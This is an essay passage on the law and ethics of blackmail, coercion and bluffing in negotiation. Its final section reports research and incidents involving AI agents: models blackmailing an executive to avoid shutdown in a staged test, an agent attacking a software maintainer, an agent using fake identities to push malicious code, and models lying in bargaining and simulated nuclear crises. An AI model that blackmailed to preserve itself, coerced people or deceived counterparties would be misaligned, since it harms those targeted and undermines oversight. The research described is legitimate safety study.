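The theories differ most clearly when we apply them to the same four demands. In the first, the busybody demands $10,000 to keep quiet about the affair. In the second, someone learns that an acquaintance has killed a man and demands $1,000 for not telling the police. In the third, a diner says she will post an honest review of a terrible meal unless the restaurant refunds the $80 she paid. In the fourth, from Robinson and colleagues, a biographer has found facts that would ruin a famous author. He admires the author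 and offers to abandon the book in return for the $4,000 his work has cost him. Otherwise, he will publish.

| Is it blackmail? | Affair | Killing | Review | Biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted effort | If he went looking | If he went looking | No | No |
| Private enforcement | No answer | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Someone else's leverage | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Domination | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
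| Wrongful act or motive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Libertarian | No | No | No | No |

Blackmail over a killing is the case people most agree should be forbidden, but for a reason that doesn't apply to blackmail over a husband's affair. Nobody has a right to hide a killing, and anyone who knows about it ought to report it. Offering to stay silent is therefore more obviously wrong than threatening to tell, and it harms the public more than the killer. Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of criminal law, would punish this blackmailer for offering to break a civic duty. He would not punish blackmail over the affair, because he thought the law should leave people free to tell the wife or keep quiet.

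The diner has her own grievance and asks only for her money back, so most theories would permit her threat. Lindgren's is harder to apply, because other diners would lose a useful warning if the restaurant paid. If she demanded $5,000, or a free dinner every month, she would be using the review to get something she had no claim to, and the domination and wrongful-motive theories would both condemn the threat. Section 21 can make a similar distinction, because she could easily believe she had reasonable grounds for demanding $80, but hardly for demanding $5,000.

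The biographer would publish if he weren't paid, so he passes the counterfactual test for an ordinary seller. He also did his research for a book, not to extract a payment. But on Lindgren's theory he is still selling the readers' interest in the truth, and on Fletcher's he keeps his knowledge and could ask for money again. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy would have let people sell silence to public figures for up to the market price of the story, because the press already has a reason to pry into their lives. Hardin sees another problem with a ban here, which is that if newspapers may pay for a secret and its owner may not, the law prevents the owner from regaining control of it.

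### What people think should be a crime

Most of these theorists claim to explain intuitions their readers share, but they had not tested whether people share them. Robinson and colleagues gave 129 people eleven short stories in which Brian threatens Victor. For each story, participants rated from −3 to +3 whether Brian deserved any criminal liability. They also answered questions about the features the theories treat as decisive, such as whether Brian could repeat his demand or would have a wrongful reason for carrying out the threat. The researchers could then compare the verdicts with each theory's predictions.

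The researchers used two of the stories to screen participants. In one, Brian demands $1,000 for not reporting that Victor has killed a man, and in the other he threatens to sue unless Victor pays for damage to Brian's car. They excluded 35 people who did not condemn the first demand or did not accept the second, which left 94.

One of the remaining stories repeats the killing but has Brian ask for only $1. Katz and Fletcher both exclude trivial demands, so their theories predict no liability, while Berman's, Feinberg's and Lindgren's predict that people will still condemn him. Participants did condemn him, which is clear evidence against a minimum price but weaker evidence against Fletcher's general idea. In the story, Brian wants the $1 as an admission of guilt that he might use against Victor later, so people may have condemned him for seeking power over Victor.

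Lindgren's and Fletcher's theories predict that people will condemn the biographer, while Berman's, Katz's and Feinberg's predict that they will not. The participants' judgments favored neither prediction. Robinson and colleagues also found that the participants' views conflicted substantially with much American legislation.

The filter makes the survey a poor test of Block's position, since it removed anyone who thought even the plainest blackmail should be legal. But at most six of the original 129 respondents could have shared his position, because 15 of the 21 who rejected liability for the $1,000 demand also wanted to punish Brian for threatening to sue, which no libertarian would want. In any case, a survey can show which theory describes popular opinion, but that gives libertarians who think the public is wrong about blackmail no reason to change their minds.

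### Agreements made under pressure

The law can also discourage threats by letting victims cancel the resulting agreements. In an example from Katz, a caterer agrees to cook for a party. An hour before the guests arrive, he demands 50 per cent more, and the hostess agrees because she has no alternative. Contract law should let her refuse to pay the increase afterwards, because the caterer was demanding extra money for something he already owed her. Lawyers call this duress. It makes an agreement voidable, which means the person who gave in may keep it or cancel it.

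Duress usually involves a threat to do something unlawful, such as breaking a contract, but courts must also decide when a lawful threat is wrongful, the same puzzle that blackmail raises. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court heard a case about a travel agent that depended on selling tickets for Pakistan International Airlines. The airline lawfully cut the agent's supply of tickets and offered a new contract only if the agent gave up its claims for unpaid commission. The agent signed and later tried to cancel the contract. The court accepted that lawful threats can sometimes amount to duress, for example when someone uses their knowledge of a crime to obtain a contract. But it ruled for the airline, which had believed in good faith that it did not owe the commission.

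Cancelling an agreement deters threats less than prison does. If only a quarter of targets go to court, a threatener who risks nothing worse than repayment keeps three quarters of what he takes. Cancellation can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because it stops them from making promises that others can rely on. Suppose the caterer's kitchen floods and he cannot cook for less than $2,800. The hostess would pay $3,000 to save her party, but he will not start work if he expects her to withhold the extra money. A court therefore has to distinguish a caterer who needs a higher price from one who is exploiting the hostess's deadline.

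Peace treaties raise the same difficulty, since the losing side usually signs under the threat of more fighting. If it could later disown its promises, the winner would have less reason to stop fighting. International law traditionally upheld treaties that one state had forced on another. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now makes a treaty void if it was obtained by "the threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of international law in the United Nations Charter. The reference to the Charter leaves room for a state that has lawfully defended itself to impose terms on its attacker.

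Article 52 does not mention economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the convention, 19 states proposed extending it to economic and political pressure. Opponents feared that such a vague rule would let governments escape from too many treaties, and the sponsors settled for a separate declaration condemning this pressure. A treaty granting fishing rights is therefore void if a state obtained it by unlawfully threatening to invade its neighbour, but Article 52 does not void the treaty if the state threatened a ruinous tariff instead.

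## How much deception a negotiator is allowed

The law treats deception much as it treats threats, forbidding some of it and tolerating the rest. Sherwood (2021), in *A Lie Is a Lie*, notes that American law imposes no general duty to negotiate in good faith. It does give a remedy for fraudulent misrepresentation, but the victim usually has to prove all of the following:

- the other party made a false statement of material fact, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision;
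- that party knew it was false, or didn't care whether it was true;
- they meant the victim to act on it;
- the victim did act on it, and was justified in doing so;
- the victim suffered a loss as a result.

A house seller who lies about a leaking roof can easily meet this description. A buyer who lies about the most he would pay usually does not, because courts tend to think the seller should not have relied on his claim.

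### Where the rules draw the line

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which most states have adopted in some form, bars lawyers representing a client from knowingly making "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. They must also disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality prevents it. The official comment, in the version published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, adds that a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement.

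The same comment makes an exception for estimates of price or value and for a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, which are "ordinarily" not statements of material fact under the accepted conventions of negotiation. A lawyer may therefore say that her client will not settle for less than $50,000 when he would take $30,000. Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, concludes that the rule permits "a degree of guile".

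In 2006, the association's ethics committee gave an example of a lie that goes too far. A lawyer may not tell the other side that a cost is more than $20 per employee when he knows it is only $20, as The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024) explains. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, state bars have punished lawyers for lying about insurance policy limits and for settling a case without revealing that their client had died.

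Lawyers disagree about how far the exception goes. Suppose a lawyer authorised to pay $15 a share for a business says that $12 is "all I will offer". The law firm Stinson discusses this example and takes the comment to imply that nobody expects to rely on such statements. Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* stresses the word "ordinarily" and argues that two of the committee's opinions treat a party's actual bottom line as a material fact. On that view, "My client has authorised only $12" could break the rule even if "We don't want to pay more than $12" does not.

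American labour law is stricter about an employer's claim that it cannot afford a raise. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a union had asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company replied that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business, but it would not let an accountant examine its books. The Court held that good-faith bargaining requires "honest claims", and that an argument important enough to make is important enough to require "some sort of proof of its accuracy". It added that each case depends on its facts, so a union is not always entitled to evidence when an employer says it cannot pay.

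Employers can avoid this duty by refusing to pay more without saying that they can't afford to. *SDBC Holdings, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* recounts a 1991 ruling by the labour board that claiming a competitive disadvantage is different from claiming to be unable to pay. In a case described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), the board's General Counsel accepted that existing law let an employer keep its finances private because it had never said that it could not afford higher wages. She wanted the board to change that law.

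Treaty law has a much shorter rule. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention, a state may invoke fraud if another negotiating state's "fraudulent conduct" induced it to conclude a treaty. The defrauded state can choose to keep the treaty, whereas a treaty obtained by unlawful force is void. Under Article 48, which covers honest mistakes, relief is unavailable to a state that had reason to notice its error. Article 49 has no such condition, so a government that produced a forged map could not easily reply that the other side should have checked it. Article 49 does not specify whether a bluff about how much territory a government would give up could count as fraud.

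### Six statements about one machine

Suppose a factory owner is selling a used packaging machine she no longer needs. She asks for $45,000 but would accept $20,000. The machine is worth $50,000 to the buyer if it is sound. Neither of them is a lawyer. The table shows how the general law of misrepresentation treats six things they might say.

| Statement | The truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: "It's worth at least $45,000." | She thinks it is worth $35,000 | Permitted |
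| Seller: "I won't take less than $42,000." | She would take $20,000 | Permitted |
| Buyer: "I can't go above $30,000. It's all I have." | He has $60,000 | Doubtful |
| Seller: "Another buyer has offered me $42,000." | Nobody else has asked about it | Doubtful |
| Seller: "It has run for 2,000 hours." | It has run for 9,000 | Forbidden |
| Seller: "We fitted a new motor last year." | They did, and the new motor is failing | Forbidden |

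The seller's remark about the motor is a half-truth. In many sales she could lawfully have said nothing about it and left the buyer to ask.

The buyer's claim about his money is a factual claim about his bank account, even though it sounds like ordinary haggling. An employer who told a union the same thing might have to prove it. The invented offer is also a lie about a fact, though Sherwood reports that American courts have very seldom treated invented interest from other buyers as fraud. A lawyer would be less safe making either statement. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* says that a "specific, verifiable false claim" goes beyond permissible posturing.

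Sherwood uses a similar series of statements to argue that there is no clear line between acceptable and unacceptable deception. "I am not prepared to pay more than £10,000" leads easily to "I cannot pay more", then to "I only have £10,000", and the seller may respond by inventing rival buyers. He asks why it should be less wrong to invent a competing offer than to lie about a car's mileage, if both have the same effect on the price.

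### Did everyone agree to the game?

Albert Carr, in a much-discussed article of 1968 in the *Harvard Business Review*, defended bluffing by comparing business to poker. "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches," he wrote in a passage reproduced in the University of Arkansas' *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*. Filled out with the premises that his defenders supply, the argument runs as follows:

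1. Business is a game with its own rules.
2. Those rules allow bluffing.
3. Everyone who does business has accepted the rules.
4. A move does no wrong to a player who has accepted it.
5. Bluffing in business therefore wrongs nobody.

Carr also thought that people who refuse to bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage. That disadvantage alone cannot justify bluffing, since people who refuse to commit fraud may be at a disadvantage too.

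Most critics attack the third premise. The philosopher Thomas Carson, who was sympathetic to bluffing, gives the example of a naive teenager who is buying a used car and has not agreed to be lied to. Sissela Bok points out that people often have no way to leave the game. People can expect lies without consenting to them, just as someone who commutes through a dangerous neighbourhood does not consent to being mugged. Business also differs from poker, where the losses fall mostly on the players. In Sherwood's main example, a salesman lies about the discount he can give on a pharmaceutical packaging machine. If the machine costs more, patients and taxpayers who had no say in the deal may end up paying more for medicines.

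Sherwood adds that real consent would defeat the liar's purpose. If both sides had agreed that the salesman could lie, he would lose nothing by saying, "I can't give you a discount, although perhaps I can." But nobody would bother to say that. The salesman hopes the customer will believe him, so he cannot think they have both agreed not to take him at his word.

Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard draw a related objection from Kant's moral theory. A person can consent only to what she understands, so the target of a successful lie has no chance to consent to it. If I ask your permission to tell you falsely that it isn't raining, I have to reveal that it is, and then I can no longer deceive you.

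Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, answers both objections with a parlour game called Liar, Liar, in which players score points by fooling one another. The players plainly consent to being deceived, and the game still works. You could also let me tell you one lie in the next five minutes without knowing which statement it would be. Sherwood replies that you could then rely on nothing I said, but if only one of my twenty statements were false, you would still have good reason to believe each of them. Strudler shows that people can consent to lies, but he agrees with Sherwood that we have no reason to think negotiators usually do.

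### Strudler's defence: a risk that both sides take

Strudler rests his own defence on the idea that people can assume a risk without consenting to it. He imagines Paolo, a puritan who announces before a poker game that nobody may lie to him. The others laugh, but he joins anyway. Paolo has not consented to any lies, but he can hardly complain when someone bluffs.

Strudler holds that a person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. He includes fairness because people sometimes knowingly take risks that others should have prevented. A worker who disables a flimsy safety guard may still have a claim against the company that made it so easy to remove.

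Strudler argues that lies about limits usually meet these conditions. A party that reveals its limit first may get a worse deal, so these lies protect both sides while they work towards a price. He does not extend this defence to lies told to someone who doesn't know the custom, or to lies about the thing for sale. He also accepts that lying may do damage where the parties already trust each other.

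Strudler's main example is a negotiation that failed. A taxi driver in Madrid told him that his ten boxes were far too many to carry. Strudler believed him, paid the fare and rented a car, and the driver left cursing because he had expected an offer. Strudler thinks the lie conveyed the truth that the trip would be expensive. Sherwood draws the opposite lesson, because the lie prevented a deal both men wanted. He also points out that the driver lied about how much his car could hold, a fact about the service he was selling.

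Sherwood objects more generally that most people do not take the risk voluntarily. Managers have to negotiate as part of their jobs, and a couple buying their first home has to live somewhere. He would allow the defence in a tourist bazaar, where everyone knows the custom and can easily walk away, but in few other places. This seems too strict for professional buyers, whose employers pay them to deal with such tactics. The objection is stronger for the couple, and it shows how much of Strudler's argument depends on fairness. The couple may have no complaint if the practice is fair to them, even though they had to take part, but knowing about it does not help them if it is unfair.

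A contractualist would also ask about fairness. On this view, which has roots in Kant and was developed in modern form by John Rawls, people should follow rules that they could openly justify to everyone the rules affect. A rule that openly allowed lies about limits would do little harm to an experienced dealer, who already ignores such claims, but the teenager could object that he would be the only one who believed them. Anyone could object to a rule allowing lies about hours of use, because buyers would then have to pay for inspections that an honest statement from the seller could make unnecessary.

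Strudler's case is also weak on whether negotiators need to lie. Sherwood says experienced negotiators protect their limits by never discussing "best" or "final" offers. If they always decline to answer, their refusal reveals nothing. This takes discipline, because someone who usually says "yes, that's my best offer" when it is true will reveal that he has a better one the first time he declines. But a negotiator who is willing to prepare can keep his limit secret without lying.

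Carson argues more narrowly that people may lie about their position when the other side is clearly lying about its own and is likely to harm them by doing so. Sherwood objects that a lie you have seen through can't hurt you. But honesty can cost people money even when nobody fools them, as in the game of sealed offers. That risk justifies keeping one's limit secret, but it justifies lying only if silence would not be enough.

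People who bargain on someone else's behalf sometimes claim a duty to lie for them. Sherwood answers that an agent acts in the principal's place, so a lie that would be wrong for the principal to tell is also wrong for the agent.

### Trust as a shared resource

Even if a lie wrongs nobody in the negotiation, it may harm people outside it. Bok described trust as a social good that we should protect as we protect air and water. Lies make honest statements harder to believe, just as the bluffs about burning sheds made sincere threats harder to believe. A liar keeps the whole gain from a lie but bears only a small part of the resulting loss of trust, so people who consider only their own interests will lie too much.

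The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using the market for used cars. It can also happen with packaging machines. Suppose 100 are for sale, half of them sound and worth $50,000 to buyers, and half worn out and worth $25,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, and they bid the price up to what a machine is worth to them on average. If every owner tells the truth, each machine sells for its real value.

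Now suppose that ten owners of worn machines claim theirs are sound. The 60 machines described as sound are worth about $45,800 on average, so that is what buyers pay. Each liar gains about $20,800, and each honest owner of a sound machine loses about $4,200. If those honest owners would rather keep their machines than take less than $40,000, they stop selling once 34 people lie. Buyers then offer only $25,000 for the remaining machines, and the liars no longer gain anything from lying. The fifty lost sales would each have created a gain of at most $10,000.

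This argument is much weaker against lies about limits, because buyers already give those claims little weight and there is less trust to destroy. Sherwood replies that lying spreads. He cites research in which one party's early deception encouraged the other to deceive, and a study that found trust to be the most consistent factor in the success of labour negotiations. A lie about your limit destroys trust that matters if it makes the other side stop believing what you say about the goods. Strudler thinks people can separate lies about limits from lies about goods, as they do when they overlook some vanity in courtship but not a hidden marriage. Which of them is right probably depends on whether the parties will meet again. Dees and Cramton (1995) take a middle position in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, that deception may sometimes be justified where trust is missing but is still regrettable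 outside a few recreational settings.

### Why a limit is different from the goods

Lies about the goods may be treated differently from lies about limits because claims about the goods are easier to check. This explains why courts would rather not hear cases about limits, and why the Arizona bar objects to specific, verifiable claims. It does not explain why lies about limits would be acceptable in themselves. Courts often decide what people intended, and an email saying "take anything over $20,000" would prove the seller's limit as well as a meter proves her machine's hours.

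Another answer, that everybody expects lies about limits, cannot explain why they are permissible, although expecting them makes them less effective and so less harmful. In an experiment that Sherwood describes, 96 business students played the buyers of a car part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the suppliers asked how long the contract would last, 55 per cent of the buyers lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. Suppliers who learned of these figures would come to expect the lie, but if that made it acceptable, any fraud would become permissible once enough people committed it.

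The better answer is that the buyer can protect himself without knowing the seller's limit, but he has to rely on what she tells him about the machine. If the machine is sound, he can refuse to pay more than the $50,000 it is worth to him. If he pays $42,000 because he believes she won't take less, when she would have taken $30,000, the lie costs him $12,000, but he is still $8,000 better off than if they had never met. If she lies about the hours and the machine is really worth only $25,000 to him, he loses $17,000 by paying the same price. Refusing to pay more than he thinks the machine is worth no longer protects him, because the lie has raised that figure.

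This also answers Sherwood's question about the invented rival. A buyer who already knows what the machine is worth to him can treat a rival's offer like a claim about the seller's limit. But a buyer who is unsure of the machine's condition may reason that another dealer would not offer $42,000 for a worn one. The invented offer then misleads him about the goods, and the law has good reason to treat it more severely.

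If lies become easier to make, for instance because anyone can forge a convincing inspection report, expectation becomes an even worse guide, because more people will expect forgeries and forgers will have more of an excuse. Verifiability also becomes less useful if courts can no longer trust the records they would check. The buyer will need to rely on others even more for facts about the machine as his own checks become less dependable. But a law that protects only justified reliance could then help him less, because a court might decide that he should not have believed the report. Article 49 avoids this problem because it requires only that fraud induced the agreement.

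If lies became easy to detect, difficulty of proof would no longer be a reason to tolerate lies about a negotiator's limit. Those lies would also no longer protect anyone, so Strudler's defence of them would lose most of its purpose. The buyer and the seller would still have the same reason to keep their limits private, but a rule that let them refuse to answer would serve them better than permission to lie. Both would have to refuse routinely, so that refusing revealed nothing. If only one side could detect lies, it could ask about one price after another until it found the other's limit.

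## How current AI agents threaten, yield and lie

Some negotiators are now AI agents. A language model is a program that has learned to write from a vast amount of text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send emails, make offers or publish web pages without a person directing each step. Most of the evidence on how these agents threaten and deceive comes from staged tests with invented people and money. Such tests show what a model does in one set-up, but not how often it would do the same in ordinary use.

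### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, the model ran the email system of an invented company, with instructions to promote American industry. The emails it read showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could send emails without approval.

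Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Several models did so even when the system replacing them would have had the same goal.

The executive would have had good reason to believe the threat, because an agent about to be shut down loses almost nothing by sending one more email, whereas the man with the matches would lose $1,000 by burning the shed. The executive would have had less reason to think giving in would end the matter, because the agent would still know about the affair the next day.

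Critics objected that the scenario left the model few options. The emails put the shutdown and the affair side by side, and the researchers had closed off gentler ways of preventing the shutdown, so blackmail was the obvious next step. Anthropic acknowledged this in the study. It also ran a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. This counts against the idea that the model used blackmail only because it thought it was in a test, although what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect how it decided.

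The models may still have been acting out a familiar kind of story. The Next Web (2026) replies that an AI playing the part of an evil AI is not very far from being one. An agent with a real email account would send the same message whether or not it was playing a part.

### What training changed

No Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). In a longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When a model with tools met a situation this training did not cover, it seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science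 fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar temptations and refused to misbehave. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests, one of them the blackmail test, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples worked about as well, even though the AI in them faced no temptation itself and only advised users who had ethical dilemmas.

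The perfect scores are stronger evidence for some models than for others. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Later models did not have this training, so their scores are more convincing. However, they may have learned about the scenario from the published study, which the models in these experiments could not have done. Anthropic also accepts that its checks cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic action on its own in some situation.

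In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for scenarios in which models from six developers would misbehave, and found several that involved deception. They warn against using the results to rank models, because they adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working with and ran each model only 20 times. If a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 16 per cent.

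### Pressure on real people

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a change to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. One of the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, turned it down. The agent then published a personal attack on him of about 1,100 words, as Mossdorf reported in *WTF*.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer's own account, reproduces a message in which the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator had usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions called it a programming god and told it not to stand down, but they also told it not to be an asshole, and none of them called for malice. The maintainer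 thought it 75 per cent likely that the agent had acted on its own, 20 per cent likely that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent likely that a human had been pretending to be an AI.

Lynch and colleagues interpret the attack as an attempt to coerce the maintainer into reversing his decision. The attack differs from the threats discussed above because the agent did the harm first, without announcing any condition. But other maintainers who hear about it may worry about refusing the next agent, so it could work like a threat against them. Punishment did more than refusal to keep kidnapping rare in America, but an operator whom nobody can identify is hard to punish.

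In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created false identities on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The agent had used these identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

### Bargaining between models

Experiments on ordinary haggling are less dramatic but closer to the work companies want agents to do. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain with copies of themselves over ten cheap goods. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Sales followed the same rule as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game.

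In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. Another model, GPT-5.2, read the conversations and rated the informed side's honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at its own expense. A score of 1 meant misleading the other side with technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The table shows the informed side's average score and the uninformed side's share of the gain from trade.

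| Model | Honesty of informed side | Uninformed buyer's share | Uninformed seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 58% | 64% |

All five models regularly misled the other side about their limits. When neither side knew the other's limit, they sometimes lied outright. In one such trial, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed that its lowest price was about $1 higher than it really was. When only one side knew the other's limit, that side did worse than the other with every model, although theory predicts that it should take most of the gain. Suppose the rice seller would accept $1.50 and knows that the buyer would pay $2.50. The seller could hold out for nearly $2.50, but a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller would on average have settled for about $1.79.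 Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side moved towards the other side's extreme opening price, which made no factual claim and so aroused less suspicion than a false statement would.

The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, averaging between 2.3 and 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant weighing the other side's claims critically. It still got the better price, so a model can fail to challenge a lie without losing money as a result.

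These results do not show that lying brings no advantage. Testing that would require setting an honest agent and a lying one against the same opponent. Each model bargained with a copy of itself and nearly always reached a deal, so its average share over both roles had to be about half, however honest it was. The models' success in reaching deals does not refute Myerson and Satterthwaite either, because the two sides' ranges of possible limits did not overlap, and a price of $2.10 for the rice would always have suited both.

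Training a model to make money had a clearer effect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it only for its own share of the gain. A trained buyer facing an untrained seller moved the price in its own favour by about 45 per cent of the available gain, or 45 cents in the rice example. Its honesty score fell by about a third of a point. Training the seller instead of the buyer lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.7 points. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away.

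When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, it reached fewer deals than before, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the available gain in some conditions. The researchers had not rewarded the models for lying. The example conversations from before and after this training contained much the same bland pleasantries, and differed mainly in the prices. The extra profit may therefore have come mostly from tougher offers, with the dishonesty as a by-product. *EvoEmo* (2025) describes a similar tendency in seller agents, which drifted towards pressure and mild deception when their designers selected them only for a high price.

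Other experiments also found frequent deception, but it was similarly unclear whether it helped. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for work, and the deception rate exceeded 84 per cent even when nobody had given them permission to deceive. With permission, GPT-5 put more deception into its bids but won no more often. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternatives they did not have, as a seller might invent a rival buyer.

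*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a game about shared resources said they would do next with what they then did. Their actions differed from their stated plans 44 per cent of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65 per cent when they had permission. The first figure may include some honest changes of plan. The increase is better evidence of deliberate deception, because permission to lie gave the agents no extra reason to change their plans.

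### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats in a simulation called Project Kahn. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

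Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini about half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but only 27 per cent at middle levels. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, so it deceived its rivals by understating what it would do and hardly ever by bluffing. Its rivals had a record of its earlier moves but did not adjust to the pattern.

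The threats rarely worked. The other side reduced its aggression after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats or attacks. No model made a concession, even when it was losing, although eight of the available options were concessions. The design may partly explain this, because the simulation declared a winner in every game and gave the models roles such as a declining power under challenge. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

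Credible threats did not guarantee peace either. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other believable, yet they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other believable, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. Each model played itself just once, so the comparison can show only that either result is possible when threats are credible.

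Payne argues that GPT-5.2's reliability made it easy to exploit. In games with no deadline, it usually announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four of its games against other models. But GPT-5.2 was passive as well as honest, so these losses don't show that honesty itself makes a negotiator exploitable. Claude matched its words to its actions at almost the same overall rate and won all six of its games with no deadline. Rivals could exploit GPT-5.2 because they expected it to hold back. An agent that announced firm responses and carried them out would not have had that problem.

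Some of GPT-5.2's opponents also thought it was a bluffer. In one game with a deadline, it had so often announced stronger action than it took that Gemini expected only a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, and a random accident built into the simulation escalated the strike to all-out war.

### What developers' rules require

Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that sets out how the model should behave. Lynch and colleagues quote its rule against "attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", which means Anthropic and the businesses and users Claude works for. Under the constitution, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should also be honest and considerate towards the other party, without representing that party's interests. It may keep information to itself, but it should basically never lie, even in small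 ways that many people consider harmless.

If Claude were selling the packaging machine, it could therefore decline to reveal the owner's lowest price, but it could not claim that she would refuse anything under $42,000 when she would accept $20,000. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions and not, for instance, to a part in a play, so a defender of bluffing could argue that experienced negotiators do not treat claims about limits as sincere. American lawyers have the same exception, and in both cases it is weak when the other party does not know the convention.

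The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec treats honesty mainly as a duty to the user. By default, the model should not mislead the user by making false statements or withholding information that would matter. Users and developers can explicitly set this rule aside, for example to have the model play a character. The rule gives less guidance on how honest the model should be with someone bargaining against its user.

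Written rules do not determine how models behave. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest honesty score of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, even though Claude's constitution explicitly addresses negotiations. The models were playing roles in an invented market, which may have made them less honest, but a company that uses Claude to haggle would also give it a role and a price limit.

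### Should an agent ever bluff for its user?

The simplest argument for letting an agent bluff is that its user is allowed to bluff. The law generally lets the owner of the machine exaggerate her lowest price, and an agent that refuses to do so does less for her than a human broker would. She may also get a worse price if the buyer's agent bluffs and hers does not. Users who notice this may switch to a developer with looser rules or train their own model. Such training can be quick. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their profit-seeking bargainers on eight specialised chips in at most a day per run.

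An honest agent gives up less than this suggests. It can still make low offers and refuse every question about limits, and a developer can train a model so that every copy has the discipline to do this. The owner can also benefit from the agent's honesty by limiting its authority, as Schelling's board did by sending an agent who could not raise its offer. If she authorises the agent to accept no less than $40,000 this week, it can truthfully say that it cannot accept less. She risks losing a buyer who would have paid $35,000, but falsely claiming that she would never go lower carries much the same risk.

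Honesty may also be worth more to an AI agent than to a single person, because all copies of a model share a reputation. Suppose bluffing earns each user an extra $50 per sale, but buyers learn to distrust the model and walk away from one more sale in ten, each worth $1,000 to the user. Users then lose an average of $100 per sale to gain $50. Any one user would still profit from being the only bluffer, but a developer can solve that problem by applying one rule to all users, much as Lloyd's does for the insurers who negotiate ransoms.

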